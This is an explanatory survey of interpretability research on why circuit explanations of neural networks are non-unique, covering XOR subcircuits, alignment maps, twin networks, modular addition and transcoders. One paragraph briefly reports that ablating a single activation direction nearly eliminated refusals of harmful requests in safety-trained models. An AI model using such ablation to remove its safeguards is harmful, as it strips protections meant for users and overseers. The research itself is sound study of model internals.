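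The raw counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Interpretations that differ only in whether they label a unit AND or NAND lead to all the same predictions, and each additional unit doubles the number of such variants. Rival circuits and rival algorithms are more serious, because they can lead to different predictions about the effects of interventions. These rivals all describe a single network, but equally accurate networks can also differ from one another. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports this for 30 small networks, whose circuits ranged from two to four units.

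### Trying to choose between two subcircuits

*Which Circuit is it?*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, examines how to choose between competing explanations of a network. The researchers trained small networks on XOR, listed their subcircuits, and found several that gave the right answer on all four inputs. Two of the best, numbered 34 and 44, were the main candidates.

Comparing outputs on more inputs did not show whether subcircuit 34 or 44 was the better explanation. When the researchers added noise to the inputs, 34 matched the network's answer more often, but 44 seemed to follow the network's raw output more closely around (0,0). Inputs far outside the usual range, such as (0,10) in place of (0,1), did not distinguish them either.

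The result also depended on how the researchers trained the network. They had added noise to its training inputs, so it learned what to output near the four standard points as well as at them. When they trained it without noise, the output tests separated the subcircuits more, but which subcircuit did better depended on the test. Subcircuit 44 did better with noise than a third candidate, 47, but 47 did better on inputs outside the usual range.

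Next, the researchers intervened on individual units inside and outside each subcircuit. If a subcircuit is a good explanation, changing a unit inside it should affect the subcircuit and the full network in the same way, and changing a unit outside it should have little effect on the network.

| Units changed | New values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| inside the subcircuit | normal | 34 matches the network slightly better than 44 |
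| inside the subcircuit | extreme | most subcircuits pass |
| outside the subcircuit | normal | 34 and 44 both pass |
| outside the subcircuit | extreme | every subcircuit fails |

Extreme values inside the subcircuit were uninformative, probably because these units level off at high and low inputs. Subcircuit 34 had the better average over the four tests, but the researchers did not consider the gap decisive.

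A clearer difference appeared in *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post, which treats the whole subcircuit as one component and everything else in the network as its environment. The researchers ran the network on a clean input and a corrupted one, then combined the subcircuit from one run with the environment from the other. They scored four properties:

- **Sufficiency:** the clean subcircuit restores the clean answer in a corrupted environment.
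- **Necessity:** a corrupted subcircuit destroys the answer in a clean environment.
- **Completeness:** a clean environment can't restore the answer when the subcircuit is corrupted.
- **Independence:** a corrupted environment can't destroy the answer when the subcircuit is clean.

Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Of these, only Subcircuit 34 also had the highest scores for completeness and independence, which means the rest of the network mattered least in its case. However, these two tests favour large subcircuits. The whole network would pass both automatically, because nothing would be left outside it to interfere.

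Even this did not produce a single explanation. Several versions of subcircuit 34 keep the same units but different connections between them, and all the versions the researchers compared had the same scores. The choice of 34 therefore depended on testing units instead of connections, and on counting effects from outside the subcircuit. The earlier, narrower lead also depended on giving equal weight to normal and extreme interventions.

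### When the mapping does the work

In larger networks, the score from interchange interventions also depends on which alignment maps researchers allow. An alignment map is an invertible function that researchers apply to a layer's activations because networks often spread a variable over many units. They then swap some of the resulting numbers between two runs and apply the inverse function to get back to ordinary activations.

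Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction on the map, the test has no content. Any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
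- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

A flexible enough map can work like a lookup table. Every input leaves a distinct pattern of activations, so the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate values for it, and store each value in a separate number. After a swap, the map's inverse only has to return some pattern that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, even if the network computes its answer in a completely different way.

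This proof shows that a perfect map exists but doesn't show that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models' task was to supply the recipient's name at the end of a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records the order of the names. The maps reached nearly perfect accuracy on models with random weights, and they could also match the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes a network that solves the task.

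Restricting the map to rotations, a kind of linear function, made the test more informative. The score then rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, and approached perfection only in the fully trained model. Using different names in the training and test sentences also helped, because a flexible map then scored poorly on the test, as a lookup table would.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) includes the restriction on maps in its definition, so a network implements an algorithm only relative to a chosen class of maps. Its main example is a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Researchers could not find separate groups of units for the algorithm's intermediate values, but they found the values after rotating the activations. Linear maps such as rotations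 may still miss some real mechanisms. The paper mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, though it reports no known case of a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model.

A linear map can also find a mechanism that isn't there. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that registers whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose, with numbers chosen here for illustration, that its activation g is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". Another direction, n, controls the verb and equals −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. Rotating the two by 45 degrees gives

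p = (g + n)/√2 and q = (n − g)/√2

In a sentence about the man, p is −3/√2 and q is 1/√2. In a sentence about the woman, p is 1/√2. If an analyst copies the p from the sentence about the woman into the sentence about the man and rotates back, n becomes 1, and the model writes "are" instead of "is". The subject's gender seems to control whether the verb is plural, although nothing in the model connects the two.

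Here the mistake would be easy to catch, because the undisturbed model still writes "is" after "the woman". The paper also reports such spurious features in real models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition that used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A high score is therefore better evidence when the map is linear than when it is unrestricted, but it still doesn't establish that the network uses the variable.

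### Whether rival explanations matter

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if people only want to predict and control a network. If this is right, rival explanations matter only when they predict different results for an intervention that someone would actually make.

Some rivals, such as the AND and NAND labels, never disagree in this way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in language models. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. They varied how common the words and word pieces in the sequences were, and repeated each search three times.

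The circuits had different connections, and the circuits for rare words were larger. But connections specific to one set of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by the circuits for most of the word sets achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between common and rare words also gave no sign of different computations. As a check, the researchers trained small networks that used separate components for two rules, and their method detected the difference. The choice among the circuits seems to matter little for someone who wants to know how these models copy text.

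The tests showed this only because they examined individual connections. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection from the selected components, rather than only those in the circuit, apparent accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points. Two circuits that score equally well on this looser test may score very differently when only their own connections are kept.

Other rival explanations disagree about the most basic interventions, such as removing a node. In the earlier example of two nodes that each copy the input, an explanation that keeps only node A correctly predicts every output of the undisturbed network. Someone who wanted to switch the behaviour off might therefore remove A, but B would keep the network working as before. The explanation that keeps only B predicts just as well and has the same problem, because A would keep the network working if B were removed.

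The same kind of redundancy exists in real language models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, this made the model rank the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the correct one.

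Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. Someone who wants to protect the answer from this kind of change therefore needs to know about both subsets. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident in the correct answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for lower confidence after looking at some of the results.

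The choice of intervention can also determine what a group of neurons appears to do. In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals, the preference barely changed. The neurons therefore seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs for any of these questions. The zeroing result alone would also fit the explanation that they store facts about capitals, but then swapping their activations should have changed the preference. An engineer who tried to correct one wrong capital by editing these neurons would probably fail.

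Analysts also cannot assume that circuits found by different reasonable methods are interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits produced by varying the analysis and found that, unlike the copying circuits, they did not function alike. The pragmatic reply is therefore sound for rivals that agree on the relevant interventions, but analysts have to find and test the rivals to know whether they agree. They can list every candidate in an XOR network, but in a large language model they usually have only the circuits their searches returned.

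The reply also doesn't satisfy people who want to know which algorithm a network really uses. Méloux and colleagues accept that the lack of a unique explanation is a problem if the goal is understanding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that anyone who believes there is one true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. In its example with nodes A and B, the researchers knew which interventions would provide that evidence. Finding such interventions is an open problem in larger networks, where a backup pathway may operate only on some inputs.

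## Networks that behave alike and compute differently

Two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it by different steps, as the two small networks that compute x1 + 2·x2·x3 do. A surrogate fitted only to inputs and outputs will be the same for both. If an analyst reads it as an account of the steps, it must be wrong about at least one of the networks, and higher fidelity cannot fix this. The argument only covers accounts detailed enough to tell the two networks apart, since a vaguer one, such as "this network adds two numbers", could be true of both. How widely the argument applies therefore depends on when two descriptions count as different mechanisms, which is hard to define.

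### Twins with the same input-output behaviour

He, Wu and colleagues built a pair of networks for *Same behavior, different mechanism*. Each network has four on/off units that update together in steps. In the recurrent network, every unit reads the other three and turns on if an odd number of them are on. The four units follow this rule correctly 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The other network is a chain, in which the first unit turns on or off at random with equal probability at each update and each later unit copies the one before it with about 70% accuracy.

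The experimenter sets the starting states, treats unit 1 as the input, and reads the output two updates later from unit 1 of the recurrent network and unit 3 of the chain. In both networks, the output equals the input 57.8% of the time, whatever the starting states of the other units. In the chain, the output equals the input when both copying steps are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.697² + 0.303², or about 0.578.

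The recurrent network gets there by a stranger route. Write s1 to s4 for the starting states, with +1 for off and −1 for on. Without mistakes, each unit's new state is the product of the other three, so after one update

unit 2 = s1·s3·s4, unit 3 = s1·s2·s4, unit 4 = s1·s2·s3

The second update multiplies these three to give unit 1. The states s2, s3 and s4 each appear twice and cancel, which leaves s1. He and colleagues chose the chain's copying accuracy so that its errors would add up to the same total.

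A surrogate fitted to these data would describe both networks as copying the input with some noise. That is a fair summary of the chain, but no unit in the recurrent network copies anything. The input reaches that network's output only because everything mixed in with it cancels out.

Recording one interior unit is enough to tell the two networks apart. After the first update, unit 2 of the chain tends to match the input. Unit 2 of the recurrent network tends to match the input if units 3 and 4 started in the same state, and to be the opposite of the input if they started in different states. With a sensor that is wrong one time in ten, it takes an average of about 17 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the recurrent network. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

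The outputs match only at this delay. If the experimenter reads unit 1 of the recurrent network and the next unit along the chain for each update, the output probabilities differ by up to 0.48 after one update and 0.07 after three. An analyst who varied the delay could therefore tell these two networks apart from their outputs. But He and colleagues also prove that, for any chosen number of updates, every recurrent network of this type has a feed-forward network that matches its outputs. The feed-forward network has a separate copy of every unit for each update, and each layer of copies feeds the next.

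### The price of a claim about mechanism

How many trials an experimenter needs depends on what they want to establish. He and colleagues consider claims that some property of a mechanism θ exceeds a value c. A rival is any mechanism θ′ for which the claim is false. For each kind of trial a, such as starting the network in a certain state and recording unit 2, let P(a, θ) be the probabilities of the possible results. The information distance from θ to its rivals is

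D*(θ) = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ·KL( P(a, θ) ‖ P(a, θ′) ) ]

The weight wₐ is the share of trials of kind a. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is how much one trial raises the log-odds of θ over θ′, on average, when θ is the truth. The experimenter chooses the best mix of trials, and D* is the evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to rule out with that mix. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since rivals can come arbitrarily close to a limit without reaching it.)

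Suppose the experimenter requires the probability of asserting a false claim to be at most α. If D* is 0, no procedure that meets this requirement can assert the true claim with probability above α, however many trials it uses. If D* is positive, any such procedure that is sure to assert the true claim eventually needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. He and colleagues give a procedure that approaches this minimum as α shrinks.

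The twins illustrate the formula when the chain is the only rival. For input-output trials at the chosen delay, D* is 0. If the experimenter records unit 2 and uses all starting states equally often, each trial provides about 0.17 of evidence. With α at 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3.0, and 3.0/0.17 gives the 17 trials above. Nearly all of the evidence comes from trials in which units 3 and 4 start in different states. If the experimenter used only those trials, each would provide about 0.33, and about nine would be enough.

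Real claims have many more rivals. The study's main example is integrated information (φ), which one contested theory identifies with consciousness. Roughly, φ measures how much of a system's influence over its own past and next states is lost when the system is cut into parts in the least damaging way. The recurrent twin has a φ of 0.28 bits. The chain has a φ of 0 because nothing feeds into its first unit, so cutting the connections into that unit does no damage. In a different four-unit network, establishing that φ exceeded 1.004 bits took a median of 39,000 recorded updates. A method that first estimated each unit's reliability closely needed 4 to 13 times as many.

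D* can also be 0 when only part of the network's interior is recorded. If one unit of a four-unit network goes unrecorded, networks whose φ ranges from 0 to 1.13 bits (the maximum is 1.21) can produce identical data after one update. More trials of the same kind don't help, but recording the other units one update later does, because the hidden unit has influenced them by then.

### Nearly perfect surrogates with the wrong summary

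Full access does not guarantee a correct answer either. He and colleagues fitted surrogates to random four-unit networks, setting each network's starting state and recording how every unit responded. The surrogates had the same mathematical form as their targets, so they had no missing terms. After fitting to 262,144 updates, they predicted each update to within 0.00004 nats, a unit of log-probability, but their φ was wrong by more than 20% in 1% of the fits.

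The errors come from how the theory defines φ. It selects the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection, but φ is that cut's total loss. Suppose one cut loses 0.30 bits over 3 connections and another loses 1.21 bits over 12. The first has a slightly smaller loss per connection, so φ is 0.30. A tiny change in the network can give the second cut the smaller loss per connection, and φ then jumps to about 1.2. A jump like this occurs in a network of four equally reliable units, where an arbitrarily small drop in one unit's reliability reduces φ from 1.13 bits to 0.33.

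A surrogate whose probabilities are almost exactly right can still fall on the wrong side of such a cliff. This is a milder failure than the wrong signs in the ecological models, because the surrogates described every unit's behaviour accurately, and an analyst who reported those probabilities instead of φ would not have misled anyone. But researchers often summarise a network by selecting something and then reporting a property of it, as when they find the network's smallest circuit and report its size.

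### Equal accuracy, different circuits

He et al. trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether a binary sequence had contained an odd number of 1s so far. All were 100% accurate. To find the smallest circuit in each, they used interchange interventions on sets of units. A set qualified if, more than 90% of the time, the network then gave the answer implied by the copied activations. The smallest qualifying set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

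They did the same with attention heads in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same design that differ from one another only in their random starting weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

| Model | Accuracy | Success of best single head | Best pair | Best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% |
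| seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% |
| seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% |

At a threshold of 90%, GPT-2 small needs three heads and the five seed models need two. At 95%, two of the seed models also need three, but their best pairs are only a few points behind those of the other three, so that difference mostly comes from the choice of threshold. The contrast with GPT-2 small is larger, but GPT-2 small was trained on different data and scales its attention scores differently from the seed models, so chance in training is not the only possible cause.

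Circuit size is also only a rough guide to mechanism. Two networks might update the running count by the same rule even if one stores it in two units and the other spreads it over four. These results show that accuracy does not determine where a network stores a variable, but the twins are stronger evidence that equally accurate networks take different steps.

### Claims that passed

Tests inside a network can also succeed. He and colleagues audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on the name task, recall of capital cities, and multiple-choice questions. They searched each model for small sets of attention heads that could switch its answer and estimated their success on a pilot sample. Then they registered claims of the form "at most k heads are enough at this threshold", each with a predicted cost, and tested the claims on new prompts.

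Of the 223 claims the researchers tested, 220 passed, after between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range 89% of the time. These results show that the researchers could settle such claims with a known risk of error. They don't show that 99% of claims about circuits are true, because the researchers registered claims that the pilot already supported and skipped those that seemed likely to need too many interventions. The more usual practice is to measure each candidate's success on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if any candidate exceeds the threshold. When claims were false by half a percentage point, this approach accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

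Researchers removed a single direction from the internal activations of five safety-trained models and tested each model on 120 to 200 prompts. The models had refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests before the change, and refused at most 1.4% after it. This shows that refusal depends on that direction, but it doesn't show how the models recognise a harmful request.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. They found that small changes in a network's design could change which of two methods it used. Both methods start by placing the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

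On an ordinary clock, 10 + 3 = 1. The clock algorithm gets this result by adding angles. Ten o'clock is at 300° and three o'clock is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or one o'clock. The network has only the coordinates of the two points, which are the cosines and sines of their angles, so adding the angles requires multiplying coordinates.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The average of 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, at an angle of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, which is one o'clock again. In general, for numbers a and b and a candidate answer c, the two algorithms give the scores

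clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor is the distance of the average from the centre. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, it is zero, and the algorithm can't tell 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but near-opposites still get low scores. Networks make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

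Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with standard attention, which had been described as a clock, with one whose attention was fixed. In the fixed-attention network, the score for the right answer depended strongly on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. After the researchers reduced this network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores. The clock formula still explained 75%, although the network was apparently not using the clock algorithm.

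These two networks give the same answers but derive them from different scores, so someone could tell them apart by fitting a surrogate to the scores, without looking inside either network.

The pizza account also left unexplained how the layer doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had confirmed this step only by checking the layer's outputs for every possible input, and it describes the layer's method as numerical integration. Suppose the average lies at distance ρ from the centre and at angle t. A unit tuned to the angle s computes r(ρ·cos(t − s)), where r again replaces negative values with zero. If many units have evenly spaced values of s, then multiplying each activation by cos(2s) and adding the results approximates an integral proportional to ρ·cos(2t). No single unit doubles the angle, but the sum behaves like a coordinate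 of a point at twice the angle.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same algorithm. They compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each circle narrows down the answer as a remainder does, to a group of numbers that are neighbours on that circle. Only the right answer is in the group on every circle. The number of circles needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

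The researchers present this as a template that networks can fill in differently, much as programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures. They do not claim that the low-level steps are identical.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock does not occur naturally. They examined the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the layer after attention, they grouped the units by circle and looked at the inputs to each group. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as averaging would produce, whereas a clock would have put them on the edge. Hundreds of newly trained networks resembled each other in the same way.

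They also prove that the clock pattern is impossible if each unit in this layer receives the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, and the phases of the two waves have the same distribution. But such a sum contains no products of a and b, so the assumption already rules out the multiplication that defines the clock. Only the measurements, therefore, are evidence against the clock.

Those measurements are hard to reconcile with an experiment by Zhong and colleagues. When they removed all but one circle from the fixed-attention network, its accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a − b. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With three circles left, the fixed-attention network was right 91.4% of the time and the standard one 100%. Two networks with the same mechanism should not respond so differently to the same intervention, so a similar first step does not guarantee the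 same overall computation. The last 1% of the variation may matter more than its size suggests, or later weights may compensate for what the disc loses.

The later paper also includes in the family a third design, in which networks receive the two numbers side by side. These networks keep both positions, which together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two positions turns the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the disc as a simplified version of the torus. But the addition discards information. On a clock face, the pair 1 and 7 and the pair 2 and 8 are different points on the torus but the same point on the disc. Whether this counts as a difference in mechanism depends on whether anyone needs to predict what happens to such pairs.

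### A test that does not name the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Equivalence therefore depends on how much detail an interpretation contains. If it specifies only the outputs, every network with those outputs implements it, and all mechanisms for a task become equivalent. If it specifies every weight, hardly any two networks share an interpretation. The clock and the pizza count as the same mechanism when the interpretation specifies only the remainder template, but as different mechanisms when it also specifies how a network combines a with b.

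Their practical test makes variants of each network by changing components that seem irrelevant to the task, then checks whether a network's internal activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. This doesn't require anyone to write the algorithm down. A score near 1 means that the comparison can't distinguish the two networks, and a score near 0 means that it always can.

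Sun and Toneva tried the test on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They generated 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm scored high when compared with each other. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and sorting networks compared with counting networks averaged 0.01, so the test seems to detect degrees of difference between algorithms.

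They also compared GPT-2 models with Pythia, another family of language models, on the name task. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. This evidence is weaker because models in one family also share training data, which alone could make their activations similar. The test also requires knowing which components are irrelevant, so mistakes in identifying the circuit would affect the score.

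### Differences of coordinates

Sun and Toneva measure resemblance by how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's, so differences that such a map can undo do not count. The simplest such difference is a rotation. Suppose that a layer passes on a list of activations x and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights W. Another network could pass on R·x, where R is a rotation, and use the weights W·Rᵀ, where Rᵀ reverses the rotation. The result is W·Rᵀ·R·x = W·x, the same as before. Every activation in the layer may differ, but any intervention on one network has a counterpart in the other with the same effect. An analyst who compared the networks unit by unit would wrongly conclude that they use different mechanisms.

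*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) argues that a rotation of the activations accounts for most of the difference between networks trained from different random starting weights. McCann studied a two-layer transformer trained on bracket strings and nine copies of the language model Pythia-70m. A sparse autoencoder trained on one network usually reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant would have. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of text, the autoencoder's R squared rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 in the Pythia models. The rotations looked completely random.

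However, a control in the same paper weakens this result. In the small transformer, the autoencoder reached 0.98 to 0.99 on rotated activations, but also 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A good reconstruction is therefore evidence of little more than the rotation lining up the directions in which activations vary most.

Some differences remained after rotation in stricter tests. McCann aligned pairs of the small transformers as closely as possible and used one to predict how much removing each of ten components would harm the other. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, far below McCann's passing threshold of 0.99. Imperfect alignment of the weights may explain part of the shortfall. In the Pythia models, individual autoencoder features also matched only partly after rotation, with average correlations between 0.25 and 0.44. The networks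 share more than a unit-by-unit comparison suggests, but the evidence doesn't show that they differ only in their coordinates.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds that deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps, can produce identical outputs and still differ in how sensitive they are to noise. For example, suppose one network passes x through unchanged, while another multiplies it by 10 in the first layer and divides by 10 in the second. Adding 1 to the hidden value changes the first network's output by 1 and the second's by only 0.1. An engineer who plans to run the network on noisy hardware has reason to treat these as different mechanisms, even though they differ only by a change of coordinates that multiplies the hidden value by 10.

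## Transcoders that reproduce a layer by other means

A surrogate has less room to depart from a network's mechanism if it must reproduce every layer's output, not just the final one. Researchers build these layer-by-layer surrogates for language models from transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active layers trained to predict a network layer's output from its input. But a transcoder can produce that output differently from the layer itself, and transcoders trained together can skip a step that the network takes.

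### How a transcoder replaces a layer

A language model alternates attention layers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are ordinary layers of units called neurons. Each layer reads the network's internal state and adds its output to that state.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders provide more readable features, but they don't show how an MLP turns one feature into another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that each feature typically combines very many neurons, each of which applies its own nonlinear function.

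A transcoder bypasses the neurons. If x is the MLP's input and y is its output, the transcoder computes

aᵢ = r(eᵢ·x − bᵢ) and ŷ = Σ aᵢdᵢ

where r again replaces negative values with zero. Feature i becomes active when the input points far enough in the direction eᵢ, and it then adds a multiple of the direction dᵢ to the output. Training minimises

‖ŷ − y‖² + λ·Σ S(aᵢ)

The training loss combines the reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, which penalizes active features so that only a few are active at a time. An analyst can then calculate directly how one feature affects another. If feature i has activation aᵢ and writes in the direction dᵢ, and a later feature j reads the direction eⱼ, the effect of i on j is aᵢ·(dᵢ·eⱼ), as long as nothing nonlinear lies between them.

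A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, without reference to the MLP's neurons. Chris Olah of Anthropic writes that he underestimated how big a change this was from autoencoders (Olah, 2025, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*). An autoencoder only redescribes the activations, so even one that is awkward to use need not mislead anyone about the computation. A transcoder's features amount to a claim about how the layer computes its output, and that claim can be false even when the reconstruction error is low.

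### Anthropic's replacement models

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic replaced all the MLPs of a language model at once. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the internal state at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The reconstruction for layer ℓ is therefore

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ)·a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

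where a(k) lists the activations of layer k's features and D(k→ℓ) holds the directions in which they write to layer ℓ. A single training run fits all the layers together.

Cross-layer transcoders are designed this way because networks often repeat a feature in many layers to keep it strong as the internal state grows. With a separate transcoder for each layer, every repetition looks like a new step. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at layer 1. But the per-layer version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer version did not. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if this reinforcement also happens in the network, the cross-layer account is unfaithful.

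A replacement model is a network whose MLPs have been swapped for transcoders. The largest one for an 18-layer research network had 10 million features and chose the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the network on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded prompts that the network got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this network and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

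To explain a particular output, the researchers use a corrected version of the replacement model. They add the reconstruction error back at every layer as a constant and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the model matches the network exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way.

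The researchers draw an attribution graph from the corrected model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs, and each connection shows how much one node directly contributes to another. The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6 of 36, the network output 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But reversing the features for the final 9 of 59 gave 91, when by the same reasoning it should have given 92.

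They also tested the graphs more systematically by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later features in the real network. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. This is less impressive than it sounds, partly because both quantities ignore sign, so the test can't detect an effect in the wrong direction. Also, the researchers point out that with attention frozen, interventions are almost guaranteed to confirm the direct connections, so the experiment mainly tests effects that pass through several features.

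A stricter test compared how the corrected model and the network responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes in their internal states had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably in later layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed the network's activations better but matched its responses to disturbances slightly less closely.

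*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to a task researchers had already analysed. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that favour years after the starting year and suppress those before it. For the paper, Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, trained a cross-layer transcoder that reached 59% token accuracy and found features that promote large numbers. But some of these features hardly responded to the starting year, and one promoted 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 1706 to 1714. Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt and measured each one's effect in isolation, so the features might behave more like the known neurons when they act together.

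### A feature for one repeated input

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can learn a mechanism that a layer doesn't have. The layer returns the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons per input:

yᵢ = r(xᵢ) + r(−xᵢ)

In the basic data, each xᵢ is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data recovers the layer's neurons almost exactly. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), until it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an additional feature of the form

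p·r(s·(p·x) − b)

which recognises p and writes p as the output. The features for the first three inputs also shifted so that they were no longer active on p. The layer itself treats p like any other input.

The sparsity penalty causes this, because the layer needs three active neurons to process p, whereas the new feature does it alone. Olah found that such features depend on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty.

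Suppose s is 2 and b is 5. On p, the sum x1 + x2 + x3 is 3, so the feature's activation is 2·3 − 5 = 1 and the output is exactly right. The feature activates only when the sum exceeds 2.5, which happens for fewer than 0.3% of the random inputs, so it adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error.

Changing one input slightly reveals the mistake. If x1 falls from 1 to 0.9, the layer's first three outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1. The feature's activation falls to 2·2.9 − 5 = 0.8, so if no other feature is active, the transcoder's outputs all become 0.8. An analyst who trusted the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the second and third outputs depend on the first input.

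### Matching the Jacobian

The Jacobian, the table of first derivatives, shows how each output responds to each input. At p, the layer's Jacobian for the first three inputs and outputs has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each output responds only to its own input. With the numbers above, every entry of the transcoder's Jacobian is 2.

Different weights can describe the same layer, but they all give the same Jacobian, so Olah prefers to compare Jacobians and proposes adding a penalty to the training objective:

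‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

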